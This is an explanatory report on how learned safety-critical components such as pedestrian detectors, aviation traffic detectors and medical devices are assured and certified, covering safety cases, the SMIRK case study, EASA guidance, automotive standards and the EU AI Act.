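| Concretion (making a claim specific) | "Safe enough" means missing at most 1 in 20,000 encounters. | The safety analysis set the right limit. |
| Decomposition | The limit holds for each listed group and condition. | The list leaves nobody out. |
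| Substitution | Results on test encounters stand in for results on the road. | The test encounters resemble current traffic. |
| Calculation | No misses in 60,000 encounters puts the miss rate below 1 in 20,000, with 95% confidence. | The encounters are independent. |
| Evidence incorporation | The test report shows no misses in 60,000 encounters for each group. | The labels are correct. |

An assessor can now attack a particular side claim instead of objecting that the detector "might not be safe".

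### Recording the doubts

In Assurance 2.0, a specific doubt is called a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim may be false, an undermining defeater is a reason why evidence may be unreliable, and an undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

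The carmaker's record might contain these entries:

| Doubt | Kind | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list omits people pushing bicycles. | Undercutting | Engineers find 3,000 such encounters, and the detector misses none. | Open |
| The test set is two years old. | Undermining | Engineers repeat the test on this year's recordings. | Resolved, unless monitoring finds new kinds of road user |
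| Some annotators skipped people under umbrellas. | Undermining | Annotators relabel the frames, and engineers repeat the test. | Resolved |
| The detector missed three of 1,000 wheelchair users in a deliberately difficult test. | Rebutting | Engineers compare these encounters with ordinary ones. | Open |

The doubt about bicycles stays open because 3,000 encounters without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, but the limit is 1 in 20,000. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers using Assurance 2.0 can defeat such a doubt with an argument or evidence, mitigate it, or record it as a residual risk that someone must accept before the system goes into use.

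The carmaker could defeat this doubt by finding another 57,000 encounters without a miss. It could mitigate the doubt by letting the radar trigger braking too, if tests showed that the radar detects these people. But the carmaker can't exclude them from the ODD, because the car can't control who crosses the road.

Accepting the risk would defeat the purpose of having a separate limit for each group, even if the overall miss rate hardly changed.

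Every response can raise new doubts. This year's recordings, for example, may include only clips that the cars selected for upload. Bloomfield and Rushby's test for when to stop is whether the safety judgement is indefeasible, which Chen and colleagues explain as meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. A pedestrian detector can't strictly meet that standard, because new kinds of road user keep appearing. The standard is still useful if the carmaker treats it as a reason to keep searching for doubts and reopens resolved ones when its monitoring gives it cause to.

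### SMIRK's published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* contains a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector, with public code, data and test records. The team deliberately chose very easy operating conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. It meets at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

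SMIRK's radar first reports an object less than four seconds from a collision. A network then detects whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. Before the car brakes, a "safety cage" checks the image, mainly with a second network that compresses and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests the object is unlike the training data, so SMIRK doesn't brake for it.

The team trained the detector on three simulated adults and verified it on three other figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. Engineers who had not helped develop the network led the verification, which used 208,884 images.

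| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

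The team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to have more than one miss. The team applied a 3% limit in the results, so SMIRK passed with 2.3% when it should have failed.

The safety cage also reduced the risk from one hazard but increased the risk from the other. SMIRK needed the cage to meet the limit on false detections, but the cage raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Most of the extra misses involved the road worker. Across all distances, SMIRK missed him 2,600 times with the cage and 54 times without it, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The training data contained no road worker, so the cage may have rejected him because of his clothes. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest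 of the encounter, so a wrong rejection in one frame can prevent braking altogether.

To test the complete system, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios that covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car. The car started at 16 metres a second and hit the pedestrian at 15.99. Half a second of hard braking would have slowed it by about 3.5 metres a second, so the brakes had apparently hardly begun to act. The test still counted as a pass because it only required SMIRK to start braking.

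SMIRK also passed 25 randomly altered versions of these scenarios, and it never braked for the false targets, which were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Even if all 50 pedestrian scenarios were a random sample of encounters with pedestrians, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of such encounters.

The safety case for SMIRK includes no tests on real roads, and its developers say that nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most records of who contributed what, which the team accepts as a threat to the work's validity.

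The evidence for SMIRK therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title, even for the system's easy conditions. But readers can discover this only because the team published its requirements, results and argument together.

### Do safety cases work?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She wanted safety analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe.

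The loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, in 2006 supports her concern. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a recent safety case. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He recommended making safety cases shorter and easier to understand, and calling them "risk cases", rather than abolishing them.

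Assurance 2.0 is partly a response to this objection. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how it tries to reduce confirmation bias by actively searching for defeaters and writing counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists doubts drawn from published cases to guide the search, but leaves testing the list with users to future work.

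The reply is only partly convincing, because developers can fill a record with weak doubts they know how to answer. Chen and colleagues still list confirmation bias as an unsolved problem with the method. SMIRK had independent verification and formal reviews of its requirements, but the 3% limit still passed. The carmaker would do better to pay an outside team to write the counter-case and reward it for each doubt that leads to a change.

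Confidence in the whole argument is also hard to quantify. Suppose a safety case rests on 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If they can only be false together, because of one shared mistake, the chance is 95%. The result also depends on how the author divides the evidence into claims, since ten independent claims at 95% each would give 60%.

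*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) shows that published methods for such calculations can give implausible results, and that their proponents usually support them with an illustrative example instead of an experiment or a historical study.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the calculation of confidence a research topic and says that in many situations engineers will judge confidence "adequate". This avoids false precision but makes the decision harder to check. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby ignore minor residual doubts when weighing evidence and leave practitioners to set their own thresholds. But minor doubts can add up. If 20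 unrelated doubts each have a 1% chance of being justified, there is an 18% chance that at least one is.

Calculations for a single step, such as deriving a limit on the miss rate from 60,000 encounters, are still worth doing because an assessor can check their assumptions. They are much more useful than a percentage for the whole argument.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent harm. Leveson complained that most papers explained how to prepare a safety case without examining whether it was effective. For *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, then identified seven claimed benefits and collected the evidence for and against each. Such evidence can show how a safety case might help, but it can't show how many accidents a safety case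 prevents.

Comparing accident rates between products with and without safety cases would be difficult because serious accidents are rare. Even if safety cases halved the accident rate, a study of two equally used groups of products would need about 70 accidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies that write safety cases may also be more careful in other ways, so a lower accident rate could be due to good engineering rather than the safety cases themselves.

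It would be easier to test whether safety cases help reviewers find faults. Researchers could take the evidence for a system like SMIRK and plant mistakes in it, such as a limit that differs between the requirement and the results. They could give every reviewer the same documents, add a structured argument for half of them, and count the mistakes each group finds. This wouldn't measure accidents, but it would need only a few dozen reviewers.

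## What regulators and standards require

A safety case matters only if someone has the authority to reject it. In the EU, a government authority must approve a new car model before anyone may sell it. In the United States, the carmaker itself certifies that the car meets federal standards, and the regulator can force a recall if the car later proves defective. EU and US aviation authorities approve every aircraft design in advance. None of these authorities has a finished set of rules for learned components.

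### Laws, guidance, standards and certificates

Manufacturers must obey the law, such as the EU rule that a new type of car needs approval. Regulators also publish guidance describing evidence they expect to accept, but a manufacturer may offer other evidence if it can persuade the regulator. Industry bodies write voluntary standards such as ISO 26262. A third-party certificate states that a private company has checked a product or process against one of these documents, but it usually doesn't replace government approval.

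Voluntary documents can be hard to avoid. Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a way of showing that software meets the rules, so few developers try another. Carmakers write ISO 26262 into their contracts with suppliers.

An approval can cover either a product or a process. EU type approval covers a car's design, while the certificate for a software update management system covers the manufacturer's procedures. Process approval suits products that change every few weeks, because the authority doesn't have to examine each version. But the manufacturer then judges each version itself, and it could hold a valid certificate while its latest pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users.

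| Sector | What the maker must show | Who checks | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | That the design meets airworthiness rules | EASA, the FAA or another national authority | Which standard to use for learned components |
| Cars in the EU | That the type meets EU and UN rules | A national authority and the test organisation it appoints | What evidence to require about training data |
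| Cars in the US | That the car meets federal standards | The maker before sale, NHTSA afterwards | Whether automated driving needs federal approval |
| Medical devices in the US | Equivalence to an existing device, or safety and effectiveness | The FDA | How to judge changes that nobody planned |
| Medical devices in the EU | Safety and performance, with clinical evidence | Usually a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated | How device law and the AI Act will fit together |

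### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA's answer to the broken trace is learning assurance. Conventional engineers draw development as a V, with design going down one side and checks coming up the other. Learning assurance puts a second V inside it for training, which makes a W. For the invented detector, the stages would be:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers set the limits on missed encounters and the operational design domain (ODD).
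2. **Data management.** They collect, label and divide the recordings.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success.
4. **Training.** They fit the network to the data.
5. **Learning process verification.** They test the trained network on data it has not seen.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the network to run on the car's computer.
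7. **Inference model verification.** They test the converted network.
8. **Data and learning verification.** Independent reviewers check the work on data and training.
9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers show that the finished component meets the limits from the first stage.

Stage 5 is the peak in the middle of the W. Suppose the trained network misses none of 60,000 test encounters at this stage, but misses nine after its weights are converted from 32 bits to 8 for the car's computer. That is about 1 in 6,700, three times the limit of 1 in 20,000. A team that stopped testing at stage 5 would have good evidence only about the 32-bit network, which never runs in a car.

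The process is guidance and is not legally binding. EASA describes the second issue of its concept paper, published in 2024, as a first set of objectives and not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The paper can still affect an applicant, because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document that settles how one project will show compliance.

### From concept paper to rule

EASA began turning this guidance into formal material on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. According to EASA, the specifications should first serve the aviation fields that the Act names and later allow AI in other aviation fields.

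The notice is still a proposal. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, which would have ended in February, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not published its responses by September. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will adapt the general specifications to individual fields of aviation.

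NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people (level 1 in EASA's classification) or work with them (level 2). A runway detector that only shows the pilot where the runway is would be level 1. If it also steered the aircraft under the pilot's supervision, it would be level 2. Level 0 covers automated information processing with no link to a decision. At level 3, the person has little or no chance to intervene in real time.

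These levels describe the human's role, not how severe a failure would be. A level 1 display that shows the runway in the wrong place could cause a crash if the pilot believed it, so the applicant still needs a hazard analysis.

EASA (2026) released the proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. It adds level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which software learns from rewards for its actions) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic). This is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap. It does not widen the scope of NPA 2025-07, so an applicant with a level 3 system has only draft guidance to work from.

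EASA also wants to regulate the tools that developers use. A tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that engineers can rely on it) if somebody independently verifies all of its output. Otherwise, the evidence should match the risk. For a network that labels runway images, the usual audit of 3,000 random labels would not be enough to exempt the network from qualification, because the audit leaves nearly all the labels unchecked.

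### The joint standard is still a draft

EASA's 2024 paper left some of the detail to ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard that the European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International have been writing together since 2019. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

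The volume of objections may be one reason for the slow progress. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The companion document of worked use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. If the standard appears on time, developers will not have those examples for its first six months.

The 2025 draft defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them, and developers have to assure it as a single unit. For a pedestrian detector, the unit would include the code that crops each frame. This is sensible because a bad crop can remove a pedestrian before the image reaches the network.

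The first issue covers only supervised learning with weights that stay fixed in service, and it leaves out information security and human factors. Developers also cannot use it for a component that needs more than design assurance level C, the level for failures with major effects. SAE International and EUROCAE present this as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology.

The amount of testing needed to demonstrate very low failure rates supports a limit of this kind. For large aeroplanes, the maximum allowed rate of major failures is usually 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which a long test programme could demonstrate. The maximum for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹, which is too low to demonstrate by testing alone.

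However, the limit applies to the component, not to the function it serves. Aviation's system-level guidelines let engineers assign a lower level to one part if an independent part can prevent the same accident. A level C network could contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic if a conventional level A part could prevent the catastrophe without it. The applicant would have to show that the two parts fail independently.

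The committee's presentation goes too far in calling safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A system can meet a threshold on single frames and still miss many pedestrians, so a threshold helps only if engineers have derived the right measure from the hazard. The draft does require a hazard analysis, which lets them do this.

### The FAA's current position

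The FAA has a roadmap for AI safety assurance but no dedicated rule for learned components. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported in July 2026 that the FAA and EASA were both still developing guidance. Meanwhile, an applicant has to agree with the FAA on what evidence will be enough for each project.

Because the agency prefers to evaluate the finished component, that evidence could differ from what EASA wants. A developer that followed the W-shaped process would already have test results from stages 7 and 9, but it might still have to test more because completing a stage doesn't show that the result is good enough.

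### How the car standards divide the work

No single car standard covers everything that can go wrong with a learned pedestrian detector.

| Document | What it deals with | Example in the invented car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronic hardware and software | A damaged memory chip corrupts the camera image. |
| ISO 21448 | Dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. |
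| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in AI components, including those that come from data | The training data contain no wheelchair users. |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a product that works without human supervision | After the carmaker removes the driver, nobody notices that a door is open. |

ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D, with D requiring the most rigour. The grade depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily those involved could avoid harm. Suppose a fault makes the car brake hard on a fast road, where a collision could kill. If the situation is common, the hazard gets a D when fewer than 90% of drivers behind could avoid a crash, and a C otherwise.

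This grading doesn't help much when a network works exactly as trained but still misses a person in a grey coat. ISO 21448 classifies such a miss as a functional insufficiency, meaning the design or its specification isn't good enough for some condition on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 then calls for an analysis of what in the data or the training could have caused it.

UL 4600, a US standard, requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address, including maintenance and how people behave around the vehicle. It doesn't set a tolerable crash rate or a test distance. An assessor therefore has to judge both whether the manufacturer's own targets are strict enough and whether the vehicle meets them.

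### A battery-charge estimator

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to a simpler component, a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the charger may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

The team left out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras. ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function as a whole and every conventional part, including the code that prepares the network's inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network. A conventional software monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate from the network. Because the monitor is simple, engineers can develop it to a high integrity level under ISO 26262. But unless the monitor can catch every dangerous type of network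 failure, the network needs safety requirements of its own.

Skoglund and colleagues then tested how the network responds to faulty inputs. It reads 300 successive values of voltage, current and temperature before each estimate, and each value is 64 bits long. In each run, the researchers forced one bit to stay at 0 or at 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. They tested both settings for 62 of the bits in each of the three inputs, for a total of 372 runs.

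The inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Forcing the 11th bit of a 0.3 voltage reading to 1 turns it into 1.2, which a simple range check would catch. Forcing the third bit to 0 turns the same reading into almost exactly zero, which passes a range check but can still cause a large error. To catch this, the monitor would need another test, such as whether the voltage has changed faster than a battery's voltage can.

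Voltage faults disturbed the estimates most and temperature faults least, even though forcing bits to 0 had changed the temperature data the most. Engineers therefore couldn't have ranked the dangers by looking at the inputs alone.

The experiment supports checking inputs, but it leaves the main hazard, overcharging, largely untested. Only estimates that are too low lead to overcharging, and the team measured the size of each error without its direction. The data came from discharging batteries, though Skoglund and colleagues believe the results also illustrate charging. They leave testing the monitor to future work. That test should include a broken voltage sensor that feeds both the network and the monitor, because the same fault may make both wrong.

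The faults were also of a kind that ISO 26262 already covers. The paper raises further concerns about the quality of the network's training data and whether those data stay valid as conditions change. Its experiments addressed neither, so the case shows where ISO/PAS 8800 begins to apply but not how an assessor would judge the evidence it requires.

### Approving automated cars

These standards are voluntary, and governments approve cars under other rules. UN Regulation No. 157 has applied since 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver looks away. An amendment raised its speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept and watches tests on a track and on the road.

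The UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a regulation covering automated driving in general. The draft would require a safety management system, a safety case, tests, and reports from cars in service. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so if this one passed in June, it could not take effect before about the end of the year.

The safety case matters because approval involves few tests. If a car brakes for a dummy in ten out of ten independent track runs, the authority can be 95% confident only that the car fails in less than 26% of such runs. The rest of the authority's confidence has to come from the audit and from what happens after sale.

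The United States has no equivalent approval. NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls, and states decide who may operate driverless cars.

### Medical devices

The FDA's review route for a medical device depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device exists. Under 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for the highest-risk devices and requires the manufacturer to show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

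Equivalence to an older device is a less useful test for learned components than for scalpels, because two networks can look for the same tumour in the same kind of scan and still fail on different patients. The FDA therefore asks for performance data on the new device, but comparing it with an older one can preserve a low standard. If the older device missed 15% of tumours, a new one that misses 15% may look acceptable.

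In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a notified body reviews the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents before the device can carry the CE mark. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which gives it some power over its assessor, though governments supervise these bodies.

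### How the AI Act reaches safety components

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that the laws listed in the Act's Annex I require an outside body to assess. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

A class IIa skin-cancer detector meets both conditions, as does the pedestrian detector. But, as with Article 10, the high-risk rules apply directly only to the medical device, and sector laws have to apply them to cars and aircraft. For aviation, Article 108 of the Act amends the basic aviation law to require this, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step in developing the detailed rules.

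According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules to allow time for the supporting standards:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as critical infrastructure and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in products under EU sector laws | 2 August 2028 |

The second date matters most to the maker of the skin-cancer detector. The requirements won't apply to the pedestrian detector until the EU writes them into the rules for cars.

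Systems already in service before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A manufacturer that retrains its network every few months will therefore need to know which updates count as significant. If a system keeps learning in service, the Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider described in advance and the original assessment covered. This is similar to the FDA's change control plans.

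### Prescribed objectives or goals

A regulator can prescribe what developers must do, or it can set a goal and let them argue that they have met it. DO-178C, with its numbered objectives, is close to the prescriptive approach, and UL 4600 is closer to the goal-based one.

Prescribed objectives are easier to audit and give a small company a clear list of work. They also limit a manufacturer's freedom to choose its own standard of proof. But an objective can stay in force after it stops being useful. For example, if a regulator kept the old objective for test coverage, neural networks would score perfectly and the regulator would learn nothing from the result. New objectives also take a long time to write. The committee behind ED-324 has worked since 2019 on a first issue that excludes reinforcement learning.

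Goal-based rules can cover a new technique before a standard for it exists, and they require the developer to link the evidence to a particular hazard. Their weakness is that they depend on reviewers who can find flaws in the safety argument. EASA suggests that, before overseeing AI, authorities consider what expertise, documents and audit access they need. An authority with two specialists will struggle to review 30 applications that each make a different safety argument.

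Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, whatever their test record. The demand is reasonable for the system around the network, where engineers can record inputs, outputs and why a monitor intervened.

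It is probably best for regulators to fix a short list of duties and let developers choose their methods. Regulators could require developers to freeze every limit before testing, keep test places separate from training places, count encounters instead of frames, and publish results for each group. These duties apply to any type of network. The first would have caught the change in SMIRK's limit between its requirements and its results. How developers reach the limits could remain open to argument.

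### Has anyone certified a learned component for a critical function?

Medical regulators have approved learned components for decades. In 1995 the FDA granted premarket approval to PAPNET, which used neural networks to pick out suspicious cells in cervical smears that people had already judged normal. A person then looked at the cells, so a mistake by the network left the patient no worse off than the original reading had left them.

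In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR as a moderate-risk device. It decides from photographs of the eye whether someone with diabetes should see a specialist, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs. In a study of 900 patients it identified about 87% of those with more than mild eye disease, so it missed about one in eight. That miss rate would be unacceptable in a car detecting pedestrians, but eye disease usually develops slowly enough for a later examination to catch it, and many of these patients might otherwise have had no examination at all.

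Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's traffic-jam system under UN Regulation No. 157 in December 2021, and BMW's similar system followed. Learned perception is critical to safety in these cars because it helps to drive them while the driver looks away. But the approval covers the whole system, including its speed limit, several kinds of sensor and handover to the driver, and doesn't certify that the perception network alone is safe enough.

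Aviation has set a stricter standard and has achieved less so far. The leading candidate for certification is a camera-based system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft and birds. Daedalean once planned to have it certified at level C in 2023 and to reach level B in 2024 for an emergency landing system that controls the aircraft directly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected date for traffic detection. EASA's AI programme manager later said that an AI traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have announced an approval since.

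Even that approval would not be for a highly critical function. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reports that level C is the target for both the aeroplane and helicopter versions. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes the aeroplane version as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems, and the pilot is also supposed to be looking out of the window.

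The newest generation of airborne collision avoidance systems, whose advice the FAA traces to machine learning, comes closest to being an exception. Its developers used a computer to optimise a very large table of advice against a model of how aircraft move. The approved equipment looks up its advice in that table, so engineers can examine the entry for any listed situation. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate such tables, including those for ACAS Xu, but these networks remain test cases for verification tools.
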